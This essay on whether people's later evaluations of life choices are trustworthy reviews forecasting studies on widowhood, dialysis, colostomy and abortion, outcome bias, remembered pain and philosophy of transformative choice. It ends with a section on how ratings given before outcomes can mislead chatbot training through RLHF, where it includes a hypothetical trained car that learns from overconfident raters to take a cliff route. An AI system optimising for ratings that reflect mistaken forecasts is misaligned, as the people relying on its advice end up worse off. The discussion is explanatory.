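| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

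Widowed people expected to be well below their usual level of well-being after five years, but by then they had returned to it. People who had lost a job or become disabled were also too pessimistic, and newly married people were too optimistic. The evidence is weaker for disability and marriage, where the errors were significant only at the 10 per cent level. When the researchers included only people who had given both a forecast and a later report, the error for marriage shrank to about a third of its size and was no longer significant. They found no systematic error for separation or divorce, but both estimates are imprecise enough to allow for an error as large as the one for marriage.

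Widowed people expected to recover only about half as much as they did. They were 1.24 points below their usual level at the first interview and 0.02 above it five years later. They had predicted 0.62 points of this 1.26-point recovery. The share they missed, 0.50, corresponds to the weight people give to their present state in the model of projection bias (*a*). This share was 0.33 for unemployment, 0.56 for disability and 0.48 for marriage, not far from the 0.45 in the experiments with coffee mugs.

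These figures combine two kinds of mistake. A widow may underestimate how well she will adapt to living alone, or she may fail to foresee that she will meet someone else. To separate the two, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people who were still widowed five years later. These people had no new partner to explain why they felt better than they had predicted, yet their error (−0.63) was almost the same as for widowed people overall. People who remained disabled were also too pessimistic, by 0.32 points. Those who stayed married were still slightly too optimistic, but that error was no longer statistically significant. People who stayed unemployed for five years did not recover at all, and their forecasts were, if anything, too hopeful, though this group was small. People therefore don't adapt to everything, and someone who expects long unemployment to keep hurting may be right.

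Gloomy people might also be more likely to lose their jobs, and their gloom would then explain their low forecasts. The researchers checked this with 358 people who lost their jobs because their workplace closed, which had little to do with their mood. These people's forecasts were too low by 0.49 points, more than twice the error for unemployed people in general.

The survey is also relevant to Levine and colleagues' objection about wording, because neither satisfaction question mentioned an event. In some years, interviewers asked about family changes just before these questions, which could have reminded people of a death or a wedding, but the forecasts did not differ significantly. People completed about a third of the questionnaires without an interviewer, and their errors were similar in size, so widows were probably not just saying what seemed proper. People always rated their present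 satisfaction first, and some may have based their forecast on that answer. If that fully explained the error, the same error should have appeared after separation, when satisfaction had also dropped sharply, but it did not.

The main limitation of these forecasts as evidence about choices is that people made them after the event. If a newly married woman overestimates how happy she will be in five years, her forecast might affect later decisions, such as whether to have a child, but we cannot infer from it what she expected when she accepted the proposal. Three of the six events were also not choices.

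*Happiness research* (2019), a University of Basel press release about the research, suggests that forecasting errors could do most harm when people have to trade material goods against social circumstances, because they tend to get used to material goods more easily. For example, someone who accepts less time with friends in return for a higher salary may get used to the salary but go on missing their friends. The German study did not test this, because none of the events it covered was a gain in possessions.

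In a 2015 version of their paper, Odermatt and Stutzer reported that people who had married or lost a job before made smaller forecasting errors on average when it happened again, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Imagining life on dialysis

People whose kidneys have failed usually spend about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that cleans their blood, and they have to restrict what they eat and drink. In a 1978 study, patients rated the quality of this life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. The healthy people may have been too pessimistic, but the patients may also have been hiding their distress from their doctors and families, or forgetting their bad hours.

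In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) measured the moods of 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people as they went about their lives. The researchers matched each healthy person to a patient on age, sex, race and education. For a week, participants carried handheld computers that beeped at random moments, about every 90 minutes during the day. At each beep, they rated how they had been feeling just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Both groups also estimated their mood in a typical week and imagined what it would be in other circumstances.

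| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own typical week, estimated beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Life on dialysis, imagined | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Life without kidney disease, imagined | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected dialysis to make their average mood unpleasant, but dialysis patients' average mood was pleasant. This was an unusually large mistake, because people can usually predict whether they will feel good or bad. The patients did not seem to be exaggerating, because their estimates of their own mood were close to what the computers recorded. Healthy people slightly underestimated their own mood, which could explain a little of the gap between how they imagined patients felt and how patients actually felt.

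The patients' mood was 0.13 points lower than the healthy people's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two groups may still not have been equally happy, since the margin of error allows for a true difference of up to about 0.3 points. But healthy people expected their mood on dialysis to be about a point lower than in a typical week, so they considerably overestimated the effect even if the true difference was that large.

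Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and happier patients may have been more willing. The researchers gave a short questionnaire to patients who had declined, and the 79 per cent who answered rated their mood at 0.74, about the same as the participants did. Patients may also have come to mean something different by "very pleasant" after years of illness. The researchers doubted this because, in other studies, the gap between patients and healthy people had persisted on scales that define each answer more exactly.

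The healthy people did not develop the illness they imagined, so the study compares their forecasts with the feelings of a different group, the patients. People also have reasons to fear kidney failure besides low mood. The patients rated their health as much worse than the healthy people rated theirs, and Riis and colleagues note that people care about achievement and meaning as well as mood.

The patients themselves misjudged how the disease had affected their mood. They thought their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, but similar healthy people averaged 0.83. A patient can therefore report her mood accurately and still overestimate how much happier she would have been without the disease.

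Former patients may be even less reliable. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 195 people who had been given a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, including 100 who had since had it reversed. These former patients rated life with a colostomy as worse than current patients did. They may have forgotten how well they had got used to it, or those who had found it hardest to bear may have been keener to have it reversed.

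### Thinking about adaptation in advance

If healthy people forget that they will adapt, reminding them might help. In *Disability and Sunshine* (2005), Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson described attempts to improve forecasts by having people think about adaptation first. Someone might, for example, recall an upsetting event, consider how her feelings about it had changed, and then predict what life with paraplegia would be like. According to Odermatt and Stutzer, the experiments suggested that such reflection is enough to reduce systematic errors in predictions about disability and about living in a better climate.

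Unlike the football fans' diary, this exercise reminds people that their reaction to the event will change. That reminder seems more relevant to illness than the diary's. Riis and colleagues cite two studies that make it less plausible that healthy people misjudge illness because they focus on it and forget the rest of life.

An exercise that raises everyone's forecasts can also make accurate ones worse. Adding half a point would bring a healthy person who imagines an average mood of −0.38 on dialysis closer to the patients' 0.70, but it would move someone who had already forecast 0.70 further away. Participants asked to think about how well people adapt may also guess that the researcher wants a less gloomy answer. And some things don't get easier, so the exercise would mislead a person facing years without work if it persuaded her that she would soon stop minding.

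### Forecasts soon after an operation

People who have just become disabled might not need such an exercise. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) asked people who had recently had a limb amputated to rate their well-being, physical functioning and health, and to predict their ratings three months later. They analysed the answers of 37 patients and converted them to a 0–100 scale.

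| | First survey | Forecast for three months later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 56.2 | 63.4 | 56.1 |
| Physical functioning | 53.0 | 65.5 | 54.2 |
| General health | 41.4 | 50.0 | 35.0 |

The patients expected to feel better and didn't, which is the opposite of the error healthy people make about dialysis. But they also misjudged their health and what they would be able to do. Many people who lose a limb have diabetes or diseased blood vessels, conditions that can keep getting worse. Some patients may have correctly predicted how they would feel if they recovered, but wrongly expected to recover.

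That explanation does not fully account for the results of a second study, of colostomy patients. Over the first month, their physical functioning improved about as much as they had predicted, but their well-being rose by only about 4 points, when they had expected about 10. Disappointment that their general health had not improved as they had hoped may have contributed, but they also seem to have overestimated how much happier they would be once they could do more. When asked a month later how much had changed, patients remembered their well-being improving by about 9 points, which was close to their prediction and more than twice the improvement they had reported.

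These results seem to conflict with the German ones, in which newly disabled people expected too little improvement. The time covered by the forecasts may partly explain the difference. Peeters and colleagues asked about the next few months and Odermatt and Stutzer asked about five years ahead, and people could well overestimate their improvement over months but underestimate it over years. The amputees were also first surveyed an average of 45 days after their operations, so they may already have done much of their adapting and assumed it would continue at the same pace. The groups also differed because the German survey counted people as disabled if they had a legally certified loss of earning capacity, which need not follow an operation.

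### Permanent and reversible colostomies

Surgeons can later reverse some colostomies but not others, and almost anyone would prefer a reversible one. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues surveyed 71 patients one week, one month and six months after they left hospital to see whether those with a reversible colostomy were also happier while they had it. Anatomy mostly determines which kind a patient gets, so patients did not sort themselves by temperament.

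| | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0–10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Quality of life (0–10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Satisfaction rose among patients with a permanent colostomy but not among those with a reversible one, although both groups reported similar trouble with symptoms. The decline in the reversible group could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' trends was statistically significant on both scales. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who hope to be rid of a problem put off coming to terms with it, or keep comparing their lives with the better one they expect. The result resembles what Gilbert and Ebert found with photographs and posters, but it involves a condition that affects people every day.

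The study recorded no forecasts, so it can't show that either group was wrong about how it would feel. The evidence for the difference is also fragile. By six months, the comparison included only 19 patients with permanent colostomies and 14 with reversible ones. The researchers stopped counting patients once their colostomies were reversed, which had happened to at least 13 by then. Those still waiting may have had complications or repeated postponements, either of which could make a person less satisfied. More of the permanent group also had cancer, and more of the reversible group had inflammatory bowel disease, although the researchers adjusted for this.

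Peeters and colleagues seem to have studied largely the same colostomy patients, but they found no detectable difference between the two groups in how well-being changed. Their analysis used other measures, including how often patients felt calm or depressed. Reversibility may therefore affect how people rate their lives more than how they feel from day to day, or the original difference may have been partly due to chance. Later research has not settled the matter. Whiteley, Stanaway and Randall (2026), in *Strategies for learning to live again*, still report that little is known about how adaptation differs between temporary and permanent cases.

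### Letting a coin decide

These studies can't show whether people choose well, because most of the people in them had no choice. Simply comparing people who leave a job with those who stay wouldn't show whether leaving made them better off, because the leavers may have had worse jobs, better prospects or more courage.

The economist Steven Levitt used coin tosses to study major decisions in an experiment published in 2021 as *Heads or Tails*. People who could not make up their minds described their decision on a website. Some were thinking of quitting a job or ending a relationship, and others faced smaller choices. The site then tossed a virtual coin, where heads meant making the change and tails meant carrying on as before. Users tossed more than 20,000 coins. They did not have to follow the result, but those who got heads were more likely to make the change. For important decisions, those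 who got heads were happier six months later than those who got tails, and more satisfied with their decision. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about changing their lives.

Because chance decided who got heads, the two groups should have been alike at the start. Suppose 50 per cent of the heads group and 40 per cent of the tails group make the change, and the heads group is later 0.1 points happier on average. The coin altered the behaviour of only one person in ten. If it affected happiness in no other way, the change must have made those people one point happier on average.

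The same arithmetic magnifies any bias in who answers the later surveys, and many people did not answer. Suppose the change makes no difference, and that in both groups half the people later rate their happiness 8 and half rate it 4, so the true average is 6 in each. In the tails group, happy and unhappy people are equally likely to reply. In the heads group, 60 per cent of the happy people reply but only 50 per cent of the unhappy ones, perhaps because people are keener to report a bold decision that worked out. The average among those who reply is then 6 in the tails group and about 6.18 in the heads group. Dividing that gap of 0.18 by one in ten makes it look like a gain of 1.8 points for everyone who changed because of the coin.

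The people in the experiment were also unusual, because they had found the site and were undecided enough to let a coin toss influence them. The result is therefore not evidence about someone who is sure she should stay in her job. For the undecided, it suggests that leaving is often better than it looks, which would fit with people overestimating how much they would regret leaving or underestimating how well they would adjust. But the main comparison is of the later happiness of two groups, and it doesn't test whether anyone's forecast was accurate. A person might predict accurately that she would be happier elsewhere and still stay because her colleagues depend on her.

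### Whether it was the right decision

Researchers on the Turnaway Study recruited women seeking abortions at 30 clinics in the United States and interviewed them a week later and then every six months for five years. In *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (2020), Corinne Rocca and colleagues analysed the answers of 667 women who had had one. Just over half had found the decision very or somewhat difficult. An estimated 97.5 per cent thought a week later that it had been right, and 99 per cent thought so after five years. They reported relief more strongly than any other emotion throughout, and both positive and negative feelings faded over the first two years.

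Critics object that only about 38 per cent of the eligible women agreed to take part, and that women who were troubled by their decision may have been the least willing to talk about it for five years. The objection is reasonable and could matter a good deal. Nobody knows what the women who declined would have said, but if only 70 per cent of them thought they had been right, compared with 99 per cent of those who took part, the figure for all the women would be about 81 per cent. The low participation is less of a problem for the other finding, that regret did not build up over the years, because the study followed the same group over time. Women who left partway through could still have affected that finding.

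Some women felt sad about their abortion and still thought it was the right decision. The analysis did not compare the women's judgements after five years with what they had expected to think by then, so the finding that 99 per cent thought the decision was right doesn't show whether they had predicted their views accurately.

Medical researchers usually measure how patients judge past decisions with the Decision Regret Scale. Patients rate their agreement with five statements about a decision, including that it was right, that they would make the same choice again, and that it did them a lot of harm. Scores run from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret). *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions*, a 2016 review by Becerra Pérez and colleagues, combined 59 studies and found an average score of about 16.5. A patient who agrees, but not strongly, that the decision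 was right and answers the other statements to match scores 25, so the average falls between being fairly sure and completely sure of the decision.

Patients may report low regret because they usually choose well, because they come to terms with whatever they chose, or because those harmed most by a treatment are too ill to fill in a questionnaire. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Patients whose health turned out worse tended to report more regret, and one of the scale's five statements is about harm, so the scale partly measures how the treatment went. A woman who suffers a rare complication may truthfully say that the choice harmed her, even if it was the best one available when she made it.

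## Whether the later evaluation is the better one

The patient with the rare complication knows something she did not know when she agreed to her treatment, so it seems natural to trust her later view of the choice over her earlier one. The same goes for Helen. If she says two years after her move that taking the job was a mistake, few people would answer that she was better placed to judge on the day she signed the contract. The argument for trusting her later evaluation runs as follows:

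1. She now knows how the choice turned out.
2. She now knows how the result feels, which she could only imagine before.
3. She is the person who has to live with it.
4. Therefore, where her later judgement differs from her earlier one, the later one should override it.

The premises are plausible, but a person can know how a choice turned out and still judge it badly. Living with a choice can change what she wants as well as what she knows.

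### Good bets that lose

Suppose a man can have $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so it is a reasonable choice unless he badly needs the $200. He takes it and wins nothing. His decision was as good as it would have been if he had won, because his information and the odds were the same.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 40 people rate the thinking behind this decision on a scale from −30 to 30. They told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that the man knew no more than they did.

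| His choice | Result of the gamble | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Won | 7.5 |
| Gamble | Lost | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | Would have won | 9.3 |
| Certain $200 | Would have lost | 15.1 |

Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result, even when the result was luck. Here it affected the ratings even when the man took the safe $200 and the wheel made no difference to what he received. In another of the experiments, on medical decisions, the researchers asked eight participants afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they too had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

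In a further experiment, the outcome conflicted with a real sign of good judgement. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the proportion in the other was unknown. The classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet when the classmate switched sensibly but lost both times, 12 students became less willing to let him or her choose for them again and only 3 became more willing. When the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

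Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of the medical cases with 692 people, each of whom read about either a successful heart operation or a fatal one. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision to operate at 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. Most of them thought the outcome should count, so they may have taken the question to be about the result as well as the quality of the decision. The 44 people who thought it should not count are a better test, and they also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96), though the estimate is much less precise.

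All these people were judging someone else. Aiyer and colleagues describe the original experiments as covering people's own decisions too, but Baron and Hershey say they did not test this. The bias could be weaker when Helen judges herself, because she has reasons to excuse a bad result, or stronger if she blames herself for bad luck.

The best defence of judging by results is that people often have little other information. Suppose half of all financial advisers pick investments that succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the other half pick ones that succeed 50 per cent of the time. A client who sees her adviser's first pick fail should lower her estimate of the chance that he is one of the better advisers from 50 to 29 per cent. If she had known from the start how likely his pick was to succeed, she would have learned nothing about his judgement from the failure. Baron and Hershey accept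 that outcomes are fair evidence when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had, and that people can learn from outcomes about the odds in similar decisions later.

Someone judging her own choice also needs such evidence, because knowing the result can distort her memory of what she knew at the time. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff in which people learned how a situation had turned out and then estimated what probability others would have given that outcome without knowing it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave, an error known as hindsight bias. Helen may have put the chance of a bad manager at 10 per cent when she took the job. After two years under him, she remembers a sharp remark at the interview and thinks anyone could have predicted the problem. A note of her reasons, written before she accepted, would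 correct her memory of the odds, but she could still judge the decision harshly because the risk came true.

Judgements made beforehand may be wrong in a similar way. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. An increase from 10 to 20 per cent is worth as much as one from 80 to 90, but the effort to achieve the first will more often seem wasted, because failure remains likely. Lewis and Simmons suggest that people evaluate a decision in advance by the outcome they expect.

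### What people remember of an experience

Helen might accept all this and reply that she is reporting how miserable the job was, which she knows better than anyone, rather than judging her decision. This is a strong reply if she is still in the job. Once she has left, though, she has to rely on remembered utility, which can differ from how the job felt at the time.

Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013) describes an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water. One trial lasted 60 seconds, and the other added 30 seconds in slightly less cold water. Nearly 70 per cent chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain. According to the peak-end account of memory, people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

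Suppose a patient rates her pain each minute as 4, 4, 8 and 6, and a second patient gives the same four ratings, then a 4 and a 2. The second patient suffers more in total (28 against 22), but the average of her worst and last minutes is lower (5 against 7), and so is her average over the whole period (4.7 against 5.5). People could therefore prefer the longer cold-water trial because they remember its peak and its end, or because they remember roughly how intense it was throughout and forget to allow for its length.

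*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the effect on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute, and rated their total discomfort on a similar scale after the sedatives wore off.

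| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Discomfort remembered | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Had another colonoscopy later | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved patients' memories of the procedure by about half a point (p = 0.006). The difference in how many came back could be due to chance, and became significant only when the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and what it had found. Compared with the cold-water experiment, the trial is also weaker evidence that people prefer more pain to less. The extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average, and average pain multiplied by length was nearly the same in both groups.

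Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with pain at the worst moment and 0.33 with pain at the end, but only 0.10 with length. Patients' memories therefore reflected the intensity of the pain fairly well but its total amount very poorly.

These memories arguably matter in themselves, which is a good reason to care about how an experience ends. A colonoscopy lasts half an hour, but a patient may dread the next one for years, and patients who remembered more discomfort were less likely to return for an examination that can detect cancer. But if Helen wants to know whether three years in the job were pleasant, a memory that barely depends on duration could mislead her. One bad month before she resigned might spoil her view of the other 35. It is uncertain how far this happens over years, because these experiments lasted only minutes.

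### Who lives with the choice

Helen's children changed schools because of her move, and her parents now see less of her, so her satisfaction alone isn't enough to judge whether moving was a good choice for the family.

A person may also judge the same choice differently at different times. A surgeon who is glad at 45 that she went into medicine may hardly think about the exhausting decade of training in her twenties. She has the career now, and the tiredness is over. If she had given up at 28, she might have judged the choice very differently, and that judgment would also have come from living with it.

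People also adjust what they want to what they can have. The political theorist Jon Elster took the title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called preferences adaptive when they shrink to fit the available options, usually without the person noticing. A woman whose family kept her out of school may say at 60 that she never cared for books. If we relied only on her later evaluation, we would conclude that keeping her out of school did her no harm. Elster distinguished the fox's adjustment from that of someone who deliberately learns to want less, and he did not object to the deliberate kind.

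This idea makes it too easy to dismiss the people with the most experience. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, for example, has criticized the view that deaf people who are glad to be deaf are only making the best of it. The dialysis patients whose moods were pleasant throughout an ordinary week were evidently not just lowering their standards when they rated their lives well. Anyone who calls a preference adaptive therefore needs evidence. One check is whether the preference lasts when the option becomes available again. If the woman of 60 is offered a free course and longs to take it, her earlier indifference was probably sour grapes.

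### Being glad afterwards

Aesop's fox is wrong to think the grapes are sour, but Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argued that a later preference can be a bad guide even when the person isn't mistaken about anything.

She compares two pieces of reasoning. In the first, she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, realizes that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. In the second, a fourteen-year-old who is deciding whether to conceive a child realizes that she would love the child and be glad to have had it, and concludes that she should conceive now. The reasoning has the same form in both cases, but it seems sound only in the first.

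Both seem to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't by then be less able to know the facts or judge what is valuable. A parallel principle for beliefs is attractive because beliefs always aim at the truth. If the truth stays the same, a person can treat her better-informed future self as an expert. But Harman argues that what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, and that this changes. Once the girl is a mother, she can reasonably prefer that her child exists, even while admitting that life would have gone better if she had waited. At fourteen, she has no child to love, so she does not yet have that reason.

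Harman argues that love need not have distorted the mother's judgement. The mother may see clearly that if she had waited, she would have had an easier life and a child she loved just as much, and still not wish her actual child away.

Another objection is that the girl will be glad whatever she does, since if she waits she will love the child she has later. Harman agrees that this is part of what is wrong with the reasoning, but not all of it. People tend to think they can't go wrong if they will be glad either way, but Harman thinks the girl can. Nor would it help to choose whichever option will make one gladder. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of life without it unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will feel only mildly satisfied at having been sensible.

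The passage of time, like love, can shift a reasonable preference. In a case Harman takes from Derek Parfit, a patient faces either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, she would obviously choose Sunday. But if she wakes on Sunday and can't remember whether the operation has happened, she will hope that she had the more painful one yesterday, because it would be over. If later preferences overrode earlier ones, she should have chosen the more painful operation.

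Harman still thinks that being glad later is usually a sign of a good choice, because people are usually glad for the same reasons that made the choice good. Someone who works on a paper, for example, will be glad she did because it will be further along. But gladness is not a reliable sign when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Helen met her partner in the new city. If she thinks of him when someone asks whether she was right to move, her answer is weak evidence of whether the job was worth taking.

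Defenders of later evaluations can instead use a stricter test, under which a person should act if she would reasonably be glad to have acted and would reasonably regret not acting. None of Harman's examples refutes this test. It would fail if some experiences made it reasonable for a person to wish she had chosen otherwise even when she had made the best possible choice. Harman considers whether torture is such an experience, but finds no convincing case and leaves the question open.

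### Choices that change the person

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that big decisions raise a deeper difficulty because they change the values people would use to weigh the options. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she argued that ordinary decision theory works only for decisions of middling size, where people weigh the options by what they value. It doesn't help with very small decisions. For example, a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes has no reason to prefer any of them and just picks one (Oxford University Press, 2021).

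Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. Eventually he had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. She asks who is to say whether he chose rightly. He had disapproved of the person he would become, but once he had that person's preferences, he approved of having them. If he had remained childless, he might have gone on approving of that too.

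Values that stay the same can settle part of the question. If he cared about his friendships before the child was born and still does, his earlier and later selves can agree that losing them was bad, but not on how to weigh that loss against the pleasures of a life only one of them wants.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul added a problem about knowledge. In her opening chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, people have the chance to become vampires. Friends who have done it say they would never go back, but no human can know what it is like. An experience can be transformative because it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise, or because it changes what she cares about. Paul thinks that having a first child does both. In a discussion that Gelman published in *Transformative experiences* (2015), Paul said that looking after nieces or babysitting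 does not prepare people for it. What changes a parent is the attachment, which depends partly on the particular child.

Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, points out that Paul argues only that people can't rationally decide to have a child in the way they naturally want to, by imagining what each life would be like for them and choosing the better one. She doesn't claim that they can never decide rationally. According to Maden (2024), in *Laurie Ann Paul on How to Approach Transformative Decisions*, Paul instead proposes asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, even if it turns out not to be happier.

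People facing a choice can ask others who have already made it, just as patients accept treatments based on other people's results without knowing how the treatment will feel. This is a good way to predict whether someone will be satisfied, but it is less useful for deciding whether to want that satisfaction. The choice may have changed the standards people use to judge it, as in the thought experiment where vampires recommend becoming a vampire.

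Paul's argument therefore supports the premise that the later person knows how the result feels, but weakens the conclusion that the later evaluation is the better one. The parent knows something she could not have known before, but she learned it through the same experience that changed her values, so it is hard to tell whether she now approves of her choice because she knows more or because she wants different things.

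### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed a compromise. Instead of letting one self decide, a person should take a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value each outcome. If these values are u₁, u₂ and u₃, and the weights add up to 1, the value of an outcome is

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃

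Where an option could lead to several outcomes, she averages V over them according to their probabilities.

Considering only one's present values, or only one's future values, has strange results. An article from Oxford University Press gives the example of a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid when the buyer turns 80. Someone who loves Disney World and considers only his present values would pay a high price for the pass, even though he expects to care little for it by then. Someone who considers only her future values would have to accept a drug, described by Harman, that would lead her to make terrible choices and be delighted with them.

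Suppose the man who feared becoming boring wanted a family when he was younger, and that he values each outcome from 0 to 10.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self, after making that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a child | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Remaining childless | 5 | 7 | 7 |

If he gives his past self a weight of 0.2 and his present and future selves 0.4 each, remaining childless scores higher, 6.6 to 6.2. If he gives his past self 0.1, his present self 0.3 and his future self 0.6, having a child scores higher, 7.0 to 6.8. The later evaluation counts in both cases, but it outweighs the others only if he gives it enough weight.

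The main difficulty is choosing the weights, since a small change in them reversed the answer. The scores also have to mean the same thing for every self, and it is hard to know whether a devoted father's 9 is really two points more than a contented bachelor's 7. It is also unclear how much past selves should count. A man who longed at eight to be an astronaut has no obvious reason to apply now, though he may owe something to a younger self who spent years saving for a family.

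In Pettigrew's favour, a person who ignores these questions is still committed to an answer. Someone who trusts only the later evaluation gives her future self a weight of 1 and her other selves a weight of 0. The drug example shows why that is too much weight, and a person could reasonably give less to a future self whose values she would acquire without learning anything. Shemmer also takes a middle position in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons*, holding that future reasons sometimes have authority over what a person should do now.

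### When a later evaluation is good evidence

A later evaluation is good evidence of how an experience feels if the person is still having it or has only just finished. It is weaker evidence if they have to sum up a long period from memory, especially one that ended unusually well or badly.

A person's later evaluation of a choice is useful evidence of how well she decided when luck played little part, or when she can look at the results of many similar decisions. In either case, she also needs a record of what she knew at the time. Her opinion of a single risky choice, formed after the result and without such a record, is weak evidence of how good her judgement was.

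It is harder to tell whether she chose the better option, because she has usually lived with only one. Her evaluation is strongest as evidence if she has tried both and judges them by things she cared about all along. It is weak if the choice gave her the attachments or values that now make her approve of it, or if she came to like the result only once she had no alternative. In those cases, it helps to ask people who chose differently. If 90% of people who moved are glad they did, and 90% of those who stayed are glad they stayed, their gladness is no reason to move. If only 40% of those who stayed are glad, the difference is some reason to move, provided the two groups were alike to begin with. Levitt's coin-toss experiment came close to this comparison, because chance influenced who made a change.

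Regret can be more informative than approval. Suppose people end up glad of 90 per cent of good choices and 70 per cent of bad ones, because they come to terms with so much, and regret the rest. If a choice seemed equally likely to be good or bad, learning that the person is glad of it raises the probability that it was good from 50 to only 56 per cent, while learning that she regrets it lowers the probability to 25 per cent. Regret loses this advantage when it mainly reflects bad luck, or when she is comparing her life with an alternative she has only imagined.

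A forecast can be wrong even when the later evaluation is poor evidence about the choice. If Helen expected to be lonely after moving, but her partner now makes her glad that she moved, her gladness is poor evidence that she chose well, but her forecast of loneliness was still wrong.

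## Why a rating given before the outcome can mislead AI training

Suppose Helen asks an AI chatbot whether to take the job. It advises her to go, and a prompt appears for her to rate the answer from 1 to 5. She can tell whether the answer was clear and addressed her question, but she hasn't moved yet, so she can't tell whether the advice was good. If she gives it a 5, her score is partly a forecast of how the move will turn out.

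An immediate rating is a score that someone gives to advice at the end of the conversation, before knowing its consequences. Developers train chatbots on such ratings, so mistakes in forecasts like Helen's can affect the advice other people get later.

### How ratings train a chatbot

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. That alone doesn't make them good advisers, so developers train them further. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer usually begins by training the model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From their choices, a second program, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score r. The scores should predict how often a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

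P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have the same score, raters should prefer each one half the time. If one scores a point higher, raters should prefer it 73 per cent of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. A simpler variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model from the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

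None of these steps checks whether the advice worked. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that this matters little when a rater can judge success at once, as with a clear explanation or working code. They think it matters much more for advice about relationships and hard decisions, where the answer a person wants to hear may not serve them best.

Ratings can also depend on forecasts about the AI itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a car that can take a quick route beside a cliff or a slow one far from it. The quick route is better only if the car will drive it perfectly. If raters prefer that route because they overestimate how well the trained car will drive, the car could learn to take it and drive off the cliff.

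### Two errors in one rating

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot how to block out her neighbour's drums, and it recommends a pair of headphones. After reading its answer, she thinks they have a 90 per cent chance of working, but the true chance is 50 per cent. She expects to rate the advice 5 if they work and 1 if they don't, so her expected rating is (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 1) = 4.6.

She is also wrong about her later ratings. If the headphones work, she will rate the advice 4, because they pinch her ears. If they don't work, she will rate it 3, because she minds the drums less than she feared and likes wearing the headphones on the train.

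| | Chance of working | Rating if they work | Rating if they don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Ruth expects | 90% | 5 | 1 | 4.6 |
| True chance, predicted ratings | 50% | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
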